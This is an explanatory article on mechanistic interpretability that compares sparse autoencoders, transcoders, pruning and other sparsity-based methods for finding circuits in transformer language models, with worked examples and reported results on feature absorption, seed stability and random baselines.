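# Comparing sparse autoencoders, transcoders and pruning for finding mechanisms in neural networks

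## What it means to find a mechanism in a network

A neural network's mechanism consists of the internal steps that turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain these steps in trained networks. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants, the weights, come from automatic training. No programmer chose them, so nobody knows in advance what each step does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program.

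A model's outputs alone don't establish which mechanism it uses. Suppose a language model continues "The parents" with "are" and "The parent" with "is". It may track the grammatical number of the subject, or it may just match the verb to the nearest noun. Both procedures pass this test. They differ only on a phrase like "The secretary near the cars", where the first gives "is" and the second gives "are". The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as one reason to look inside models, because two models can behave identically on a benchmark while one relies on a general rule and the other on a brittle shortcut.

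Researchers have built several kinds of tool for the job, and they have tried them mostly on language models with the transformer architecture.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard description, which Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out for newcomers, the model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, and both parts add their output to the vector without overwriting it. If r_i is the vector at one token after layer i, a_i the attention output and m_i the MLP output, then

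r_i = r_(i−1) + a_i + m_i

where r_0 is the vector from the initial lookup. This running sum is the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it, so layers far apart can interact directly. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns them into probabilities for the next token.

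Attention heads move information between tokens. Each attention part contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their results to the residual stream independently. At a given token, a head assigns proportions to that token and the earlier ones, then copies over a mixture of their information in those proportions. One set of weights determines the proportions, and another determines what information is copied.

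The MLP processes each token separately. It multiplies the stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A second matrix then brings the list back to the length of the stream vector. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. Their values are the MLP activations, and the result of the second multiplication is the MLP output. Some comparisons between methods depend on which of the two the researchers used.

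A network's weights stay the same for every input once training is over. Its activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. A method for finding mechanisms can work on either.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

One way to look for mechanisms is to record what each neuron responds to. This sometimes works in image classifiers, where researchers have found neurons that detect curves. It often fails in language models because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A single neuron might be active on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script.

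The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents a feature of the input, such as "this is French", as a direction in the space of activations. An activation vector is then a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A space with n dimensions can contain only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Because most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store far more features than it has dimensions, with only occasional interference among them.

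Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case of superposition. Two features, each either absent (0) or present (1), share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A readout can take the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second. This is correct unless both features are present, when they cancel and h is 0. If each feature occurs independently on 5% of inputs, both are present on one input in 400. The readout has to be nonlinear, because the best linear one captures only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. Three features fit into two dimensions in a similar way, as vectors 120 degrees apart. When only one is present, the readouts for the other two are negative, and a ReLU sets them to zero. When all three are equally strong, their vectors sum to zero, so no readout can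 distinguish that state from the absence of all three.

At least small networks do learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny ReLU networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

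If a layer stores more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, so some neurons must be polysemantic. But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature. For example, if two features are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees relative to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features. Shi and colleagues also describe polysemantic units in models with spare capacity, and they note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. The extent of the problem is also in dispute, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found neurons to be a better unit of analysis than most of the field had assumed.

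The residual stream is harder to interpret than the MLP. Each MLP neuron has its own nonlinearity, which gives features some reason to line up with neurons. No nonlinearity acts separately on each entry of the residual stream. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices around it to match would give a model with identical behaviour, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything.

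Superposition also makes a network's weights harder to interpret. A researcher can measure how strongly one feature drives another by projecting the weight matrix between them onto their two directions. When feature directions overlap, the result also includes contributions from other features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes this as a central obstacle to explaining a model's behaviour in general, rather than one example at a time.

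### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a small set of units and the connections between them, proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. A unit is whatever a method treats as one part, such as a neuron, an attention head, a learned direction or a weight. One well-known circuit uses two attention heads to continue repeated text. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with the name Dursley, split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". At the token "urs", the first head records that the previous token was "D". When "D" appears again, the second head finds the place with that record and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

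A proposed mechanism needs to be tested, usually by ablation. This means replacing a unit's value with something uninformative, running the rest of the calculation as normal, and seeing what changes. Three kinds of replacement are common.

- Zero ablation sets the value to 0. It is simple, but a unit may never be near 0 in normal operation, so later layers can receive activations unlike any they met in training.
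- Mean ablation sets the value to its average over some dataset. This erases what the unit conveys about the particular input and keeps what is common to all of them. The dataset matters. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, averaged over general training text, while Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, averaged over examples of the task, so that their ablated units still carried information about the kind of sentence involved.
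- The third option takes the unit's value from a contrasting input. Marks and colleagues run the model on "The teacher", but give one unit the value it has on "The teachers". If the model's preference shifts from "is" towards "are", the unit carries information about number. Everything that the two inputs have in common stays in place.

The choice among these can change a circuit's score considerably.

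Ablating units one by one is slow when there are millions of them, so researchers often use attribution, which estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients. They multiply the change in a unit's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that unit. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every unit at once. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it is inaccurate where the output responds nonlinearly to the change.

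### Scoring a circuit

Two scores are standard, and both need a number m that measures performance on the task. For verb agreement, m can be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit and "empty" for the model with every unit ablated. To obtain m(C), ablate everything outside the circuit. Then

sufficiency = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(M) − m(empty))

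Marks and colleagues call this quantity faithfulness, as many papers do. It is the share of the model's performance that the circuit reproduces alone. Subtracting the fully ablated model's score matters because that model can still favour one answer, and the circuit isn't responsible for that preference.

Necessity is one minus the share of performance that remains when the circuit is ablated and the rest of the model is left intact. The formula gives that share when the ablated model takes the place of C. Papers that report completeness usually give the remaining share itself, so a lower number is better in those papers.

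In an invented example, the whole model favours "are" over "is" by a logit difference of 4.0 on sentences such as "The parents", which means odds of about 55 to 1. With everything ablated, the difference is 0.5, a slight lean towards "are" whatever the subject. The proposed circuit alone gives 3.3, so its sufficiency is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.80. Ablating only the circuit gives 1.9. The surviving share is then (1.9 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.40, so the circuit's necessity is 0.60. The circuit can do most of the task, but the model can still do a good part of it without the circuit. Some units outside the circuit probably duplicate its work, and an explanation that leaves them out is incomplete.

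Sufficiency can also exceed 1. If the circuit omits units that normally push towards "is", it may reach a difference of 4.7 and score 1.2, overshooting the full model. Neither score means much without the circuit's size, because the whole model is itself a perfectly sufficient and necessary circuit. Arora and colleagues therefore plot both scores against the number of units kept, while Gao and colleagues fix a target level of performance and look for the smallest circuit that reaches it. Size also depends on what one counts. Gao and colleagues count a neuron that reads from one entry of the stream and writes to another as three nodes and two edges.

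High scores are not enough to show that a method has found a mechanism. Shi and colleagues separate six claims that one might make about a feature, such as "the subject is plural". The weakest is that the activations carry some information about plurality. A stronger claim is that a readout of a stated kind recovers this information accurately, and a still stronger one is that the method has found the direction the network itself uses. The fourth, a different sort of claim, is that the model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces the original activation. The fifth is the causal claim that changing the feature changes the verb by the proposed route. The sixth and most demanding is mechanistic faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly predicts what happens, inside the network and in its output, under changes that were not used to build it. The claims are not strictly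 ordered, because a substitute can preserve a model's behaviour and still compute it differently.

### What each method makes sparse

All the methods are meant to produce a description in which only a few things matter at a time. They differ in what they make sparse, meaning mostly zero or mostly absent. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the number of nonzero entries.

| Method | What it makes sparse | What it returns |
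|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations at one place in the network | A dictionary of learned directions, few of them active on any input |
| Transcoder | The input-output function of a layer, usually an MLP | A substitute for the layer, with few active features on any input |
| Pruning | The units and connections kept for a task | A subgraph of the original network |
| Weight masking | The individual weights kept for a task | A subset of the original weights |
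| Sparse training | All the weights of a new network | A network in which each neuron has few connections |
| Weight decomposition | The parts of the weights that matter on any one input | Simple components that add up to the original weights |

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are separate models trained to describe a network without changing it. According to the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an autoencoder describes what the network represents at a point, while a transcoder describes how a module transforms that representation. Both learn directions that researchers also call features, in the hope that they match the features the network itself uses. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of a real model's true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that without such a list, a genuine feature and a by-product of the reconstruction can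 look the same. Gao and colleagues also worry that circuits built from learned features may partly reflect the researcher's choice of description.

Pruning and weight masking avoid that worry because everything they keep was already in the network. But what they keep may be hard to interpret. A circuit of forty polysemantic neurons, for example, can be correct and still explain little. Sparse training addresses this by forcing most weights to zero during training, which leaves the network little room to spread a concept over many neurons. In their sparsest models, Gao and colleagues keep only about one weight in a thousand. However, this method produces a new model that is expensive to train and weaker than an ordinary one of the same size, while most of the models people want to understand already exist. Weight decomposition splits the weights of existing models into components, but researchers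 have so far tried it only on small models.

Because the methods return such different things, it helps to ask the same three questions about each: what does it return, what does it leave out, and what test would show it wrong? A dictionary for one layer, for instance, doesn't show how its features arose in earlier layers. A pruned circuit may apply only to the task used to find it. The third question is hardest to answer for transcoders, because a transcoder is trained on the layer's outputs and can match them using a shortcut that the layer doesn't use. Checking that the outputs match on familiar text would not expose the shortcut, but a failed prediction on unfamiliar text, or after an ablation, could.

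## Sparse autoencoders: describing what a layer represents

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to reproduce the activations of a larger one. Its single hidden layer has many more entries, called features, than the activation vector, but only a few may be nonzero at a time. If the superposition hypothesis holds, training should recover the directions in which the larger network stores its own features.

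Researchers first run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations at one place. Marks and colleagues did this with Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. They trained separate autoencoders for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. They trained each one on activations from about two billion tokens and gave it 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries.

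For an activation x, the autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder W_enc has one row per feature. σ is an activation function such as the ReLU, so f lists how active each feature is, with no negative values. The decoder W_dec has one column per feature, which is that feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of directions, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus a constant. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the average of

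‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of f to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the original design, S(f) is the L1 norm, which here is the sum of the feature activations. Researchers hold every direction at length 1 because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to match. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out, only the reconstruction term is directly linked to the network's behaviour. Researchers add the penalty in the hope that a sparser description will be more meaningful.

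Researchers label a feature after training, based on the passages that activate it most and the output tokens it makes more or less likely.

### Three directions in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two entries and the network stores three features, in the directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8). On some input, only the third feature is present, with strength 2, so x = (1.2, 1.6). Both 2d₃ and 1.2d₁ + 1.6d₂ reconstruct x perfectly. The L1 penalty is 2λ for the first and 2.8λ for the second, so training favours the first, which is the correct description.

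The encoder still has to find it. If each encoder row equals its feature's direction and the biases are zero, the three scores are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. A ReLU keeps all three, so the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), twice as long as it should be. A bias of −1.6 on every feature sets the first two activations to zero but also reduces the third from 2.0 to 0.4. Larger encoder weights could restore the 2.0, but the activations would then be wrong when the feature is present at other strengths.

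The L1 penalty also makes the autoencoder systematically underestimate activations, an error called shrinkage. For example, with λ = 0.1, the activation f that minimises (2 − f)² + 0.1f is 1.95, not 2.

The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong features. If the network had only the first two features, and they often occurred together in these proportions, a single feature along d₃ would still give the lower penalty. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this composition in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, and give the example of an autoencoder that learns "red triangle" in place of "red" and "triangle".

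### What the variants change

Most variants change how the encoder decides which features are active. The TopK autoencoder in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) drops the L1 penalty and keeps only the k highest scores on each token. With k = 1, it gives exactly 2 in the example above, so there is no shrinkage. Researchers can also set L0 directly by choosing k, instead of searching for a suitable λ.

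The same researchers also reduced the number of dead features, which stop activating during training and waste capacity. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died in their tests. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones miss. With both changes, only 7% of features were dead in a 16-million-feature autoencoder trained on GPT-4 activations.

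TopK uses the same number of features for every token, however complicated the token is. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) relaxes this by keeping the n × k highest activations across a batch of n tokens, so one token may get 20 features and another 60. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this rule, because otherwise a token's features would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. On Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK across a range of values of k.

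JumpReLU autoencoders give each feature its own threshold, setting scores below it to 0 and leaving scores above it unchanged. In the example, a threshold of 1.7 removes the two false positives and leaves the third feature at 2.0. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) combines these thresholds with a direct penalty on L0. A tiny change in a threshold usually has no effect on the loss for a given activation, so the ordinary gradient is zero. The paper instead estimates a usable gradient from the scores in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, the reconstructions were at least as accurate as TopK's at the same sparsity. Both methods produced some hard-to-interpret features that were active on more than 10% of tokens, but these made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000.

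None of these changes addresses the bias toward "red triangle", which comes from sparsity itself. Matryoshka autoencoders change the reconstruction term instead, mainly to prevent a related fault called absorption.

### From features to a circuit

To explain a behaviour, researchers need to know which features at which places in the network produce it. Marks and colleagues start by writing each activation as

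x = x̂ + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. Because ε is included, the equation is exact, and substituting the right-hand side into the model changes nothing. Every feature at every token position becomes a node in a graph, and so does every ε.

They then estimate how much each node affects the output, using pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Simple attribution takes the gradient at the node's value on one of the two inputs. This underestimates the effect in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they use integrated gradients, which take the gradient at ten evenly spaced points between the node's two values. They keep the nodes whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold. They score each edge similarly, multiplying how much the upstream node changes the downstream one by how much the downstream one changes the output. To test the resulting circuit, they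 mean-ablate everything outside it.

The task was verb agreement in Pythia-70M, in four constructions ranging from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to match "athlete", not "managers". Feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Arora and colleagues later re-examined this comparison. Ablating only a few nodes of the feature circuit destroyed performance. These scores cover only layer 2 onward, because features in the earliest layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from those used to find the circuit.

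For the sentences with "that the managers like", the researchers labelled a circuit of 86 nodes by hand. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others mark the start of the relative clause. At the end of the clause, attention carries the subject's number forward, and further features promote the matching verb form. More than 85% of the features also appear in the circuit for phrases like "The secretaries near the cars", so the model seems to treat the two constructions similarly. This algorithm is plausible and much more informative than a list of attention heads. But the researchers set a high threshold to keep the labelling manageable, and the labelled circuit has a sufficiency of only 0.21, so about four fifths of the performance lies outside it.

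### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether their labels were good enough to act on. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set of biographies, the classifier got the profession right 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

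The circuit for this classifier contained 67 features. One feature responds to female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words like "husband". Another responds to "RN" and "nurse". The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession and ablated them, without using any balanced data.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on the worst group |
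|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After ablation and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. A simpler method, which gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to 20 hand-picked keywords, reached 83.3% accuracy on profession.

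This is stronger evidence than a sufficiency score, because human readers predicted what each feature did and their predictions held on data they had not used. The circuit didn't have to be complete, though, because finding most of the features that carried gender was enough for this purpose.

### The steps between features

Because an autoencoder describes activations and not the computation between them, the edges of a feature circuit are hard to explain. Take a feature with direction d in the residual stream, and a feature in the MLP's output whose encoder row is e. Neuron j reads from the stream with weights w_j and writes to it with weights u_j. Leaving normalisation aside, a small increase in the first feature changes the second one's score, per unit of increase, by

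Σ_j (e · u_j) g_j (w_j · d)

Here g_j is the slope of the neuron's nonlinearity, which for a ReLU is 1 if the neuron is active on this input and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every neuron in the layer (2,048 in Pythia-70M), and the sparsity of the two dictionaries doesn't reduce the number of terms. An explanation of the edge therefore has to involve the same polysemantic neurons that the features were supposed to replace.

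The edge also changes from input to input, because the rest of the stream determines which neurons are active. An average over many inputs would hide this variation. Suppose one neuron contributes +1 to the sum and another −1. The first feature has no effect on the second through these neurons when the input activates both, but a strong effect when the input activates only the first neuron.

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe such gradient-based edge scores as fast but lower in quality. Their software library for finding feature circuits, *circuit-tracer*, uses transcoders, which replace the MLP and so remove its neurons from the path.

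### What the error node hides

The reconstruction errors in Pythia-70M held between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations, but variance is a poor guide to importance. The autoencoder for the residual stream after the third layer explained 96% of the variance. Yet when Marks and colleagues replaced the real activation with its reconstruction, the model's loss rose by 0.55 nats, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 42%. In the agreement circuits, removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely damaged performance and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Removing those of the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

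An error node is a whole vector with hundreds of entries and no label, so a circuit can have few nodes and still leave much of its effect unexplained. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but have not eliminated it. When Gao and colleagues substituted a 16-million-feature autoencoder's reconstruction into GPT-4, the model's loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on an older measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the activation to zero. Zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

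### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries cause a problem called feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has separate features for commas, full stops and question marks and none for punctuation in general. If the network uses the general category, the larger dictionary no longer shows it. Bussmann and colleagues cite a finding by Leask and colleagues that after dictionary size doubled, only about a third of the features in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest represented old concepts more sparsely.

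Some splits do little harm. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found one feature for tokens that start with a capital "L" and another for tokens that start with a lowercase "l", both easy for a researcher to spot. They were more concerned about absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate on particular cases because a more specific feature activates instead.

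Their main example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B that appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. Instead, a separate feature for "short" is active, and its direction contains a small "starts with S" component. This component is about a fifth as large as in the general feature, but the "short" feature is about five times as active, so the component contributes a similar amount. When they ablated the "short" feature, the model's preference for the letter S fell sharply. Ablation had no significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature. Someone using the general feature to detect words that start with S would therefore miss "short" without knowing it.

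The sparsity penalty produces absorption whenever one feature implies another. For example, the word "short" might be represented by two perpendicular directions, "starts with S" and "short", each with strength 1. Two separate features need activations of 1 and 1, for an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions needs one activation of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The reconstruction is perfect either way, but the single feature has lower L1 and L0, so switching from L1 to TopK or JumpReLU doesn't help. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another, even though the data still satisfied every assumption of the method.

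To measure absorption in language models, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, to recognise first letters from the activations. Among the tokens the probe classifies correctly, the absorption rate is the share on which the general features are inactive and one specific feature represents the letter instead. This probably undercounts absorption, since it misses cases where several features represent the letter together. Average rates reached about 0.35 in the dictionaries that Shi and colleagues survey, and were higher in larger and sparser ones. Shi and colleagues also caution that the probe represents a human concept and not necessarily a unit the model uses, so a dictionary may depart from the expected list of features and still describe the model correctly. The experiment on "short" answers this concern only for that one feature.

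Matryoshka autoencoders target absorption directly. Bussmann and colleagues divided a dictionary of 65,536 features into nested groups, the smallest containing the first 2,048. Each group has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up the errors:

Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m uses only the first m features. If a feature for female names in the smallest group went silent on "Lily", the reconstruction from that group would get worse, because the specific "Lily" feature sits in a later group and cannot make up for it there. With an average of 40 active features on Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for BatchTopK. The number of features needed to identify a first letter fell from three to one. In exchange, the share of variance explained dropped from 72% to 70%, and training took about 50% longer. That is a large improvement at a modest price, although the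 test covers only spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026) still treats splitting, absorption and composition as problems for a new design to solve.

### Different seeds, different features

The random weights an autoencoder starts from affect which features it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They then paired features across the two dictionaries to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both matched those of the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

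By this standard, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, where each had 32,768 features, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where each had 131,000. When nine dictionaries were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Many of these features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in the other dictionary responded to word fragments, often in foreign languages. A single training run therefore misses some meaningful features.

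How much the features overlap between seeds depends on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and L1 than with TopK, and more after longer training, but less in larger dictionaries and when more features were active at once. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that stability falls as the number of active features (k) rises, from about 64% of features stable across seeds at k = 64 to 56% at k = 128 and almost none at k = 256.

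Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a less pessimistic reading in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their experiments, the stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Different seeds also tended to find the same small subspace but divide it into different features. A circuit built from stable features is thus less arbitrary than one would expect from the 30% figure. Researchers may also be able to identify unstable features without a second training run. In *Neighbor Crowding*, six statistics from a single run predicted which features were stable with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

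## Do sparse autoencoder features beat simple baselines?

Researchers have no list of a model's true features, so they score dictionaries indirectly, by how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, how easy its features are to label, and how useful those features are for some task. These scores mean little without a comparison. If a partly random dictionary scores about as well, or a method that needs less compute does the task better, a good score is weak evidence that the autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

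### Recovering known features

With artificial data, researchers can choose the true features themselves. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

x = Σ_i b_i c_i f_i

where f_i is a feature's direction, c_i is its strength, and b_i is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. On average, 20 features are present at once. The researchers trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so the size and sparsity were exactly right.

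When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to identify the features, so the other three failed because of limitations in their methods.

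In real models some features are far more common than others. In a second test, the most common feature was present on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 316,000. All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. The frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most common tenth of the features accounted for about 63% of all feature activations. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well while missing most of the features.

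The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike real ones. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions, with an average best similarity of 0.64 at an L0 of 20, against 0.31 to 0.44 for the others.

### Autoencoders with random parts

In tests on real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with versions that had one part fixed, or nearly fixed, at random values. Each comparison tests whether a score depends on the autoencoder learning that part.

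- In the frozen decoder, the feature directions are random and only the encoder learns. If a score stays high, it doesn't depend on learning the right directions.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights largely determine which inputs activate each feature. Training adjusts only the thresholds and the directions. A high score here doesn't depend on learning when a feature should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A high score means that large changes of direction are unnecessary.

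These are the results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Probing with five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
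| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the one or five features most related to a concept, such as the sentiment of a review. Guessing would score 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers copy some feature values from one word to another. For example, copying values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

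They also measured interpretability by having one language model describe each feature and another use the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the feature. The predictions' accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.87 for the soft-frozen one. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

The paper compares the best frozen version on each measure with the trained autoencoder, and the scores are 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. On two of the three measures, the best frozen version is the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in this space typically have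 a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary true direction lying within reach of any starting point is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but this rules out only exact matches, and the soft-frozen decoder can still learn many partial ones.

The fully frozen versions are a cleaner test, and their results are mixed. The frozen decoder nearly matches the trained autoencoder in probing with a single feature, probably because a few of its 73,728 random directions fit any given concept by chance. It does much worse at editing, where an edit that changed nothing would score 0.5. We can learn little about either kind of autoencoder from editing scores in the other places tested, because even the trained ones reached only about 0.51 in a later layer of Gemma and 0.53 in Llama 3 8B. One failed dictionary in Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored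 0.49.

Across the two models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better than the frozen versions in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for editing. But the margins are often small, so a high score for probing or interpretability is not enough to show that a dictionary contains the network's own features. The features may still be right, since these measures may be too coarse to distinguish right features from wrong ones. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, and recommend judging new autoencoders by their margin over frozen versions.

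### Autoencoders trained on random networks

One can also randomise the language model and train the autoencoder normally. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained TopK autoencoders on the activations. They had a language model describe each feature, then tested whether a model given the description could identify the tokens that activated the feature.

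In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones, but the gap was wider in the smallest models. A random network still converts each token to the same vector every time, and its later layers preserve much of that information. One feature in a random network responded to the word "trainers" and another to "small". Such features are easy to describe accurately, even though the network hasn't learned anything. When each token instead got a new random vector at every occurrence, the descriptions were hardly better than chance.

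Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract, while in random models most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So autoencoders may well find learned concepts in trained models, but an average interpretability score doesn't show that they do.

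### Detecting a known concept

If features correspond to real concepts, they should help with practical tasks such as probing for a property of a text. The standard probing method is logistic regression on the raw activations. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features might do better when labelled examples are scarce or unreliable, because it has fewer ways to fit noise.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoder features on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether an athlete plays basketball or whether a headline made the front page. They took activations from Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text. To build the autoencoder probes, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared these probes with five standard methods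 applied to the raw activations, including ordinary logistic regression.

They tested whether adding autoencoder probes to these five methods improved performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and scored it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding the probes slightly lowered average test performance. Adding them also brought no average gain when training data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, autoencoder probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

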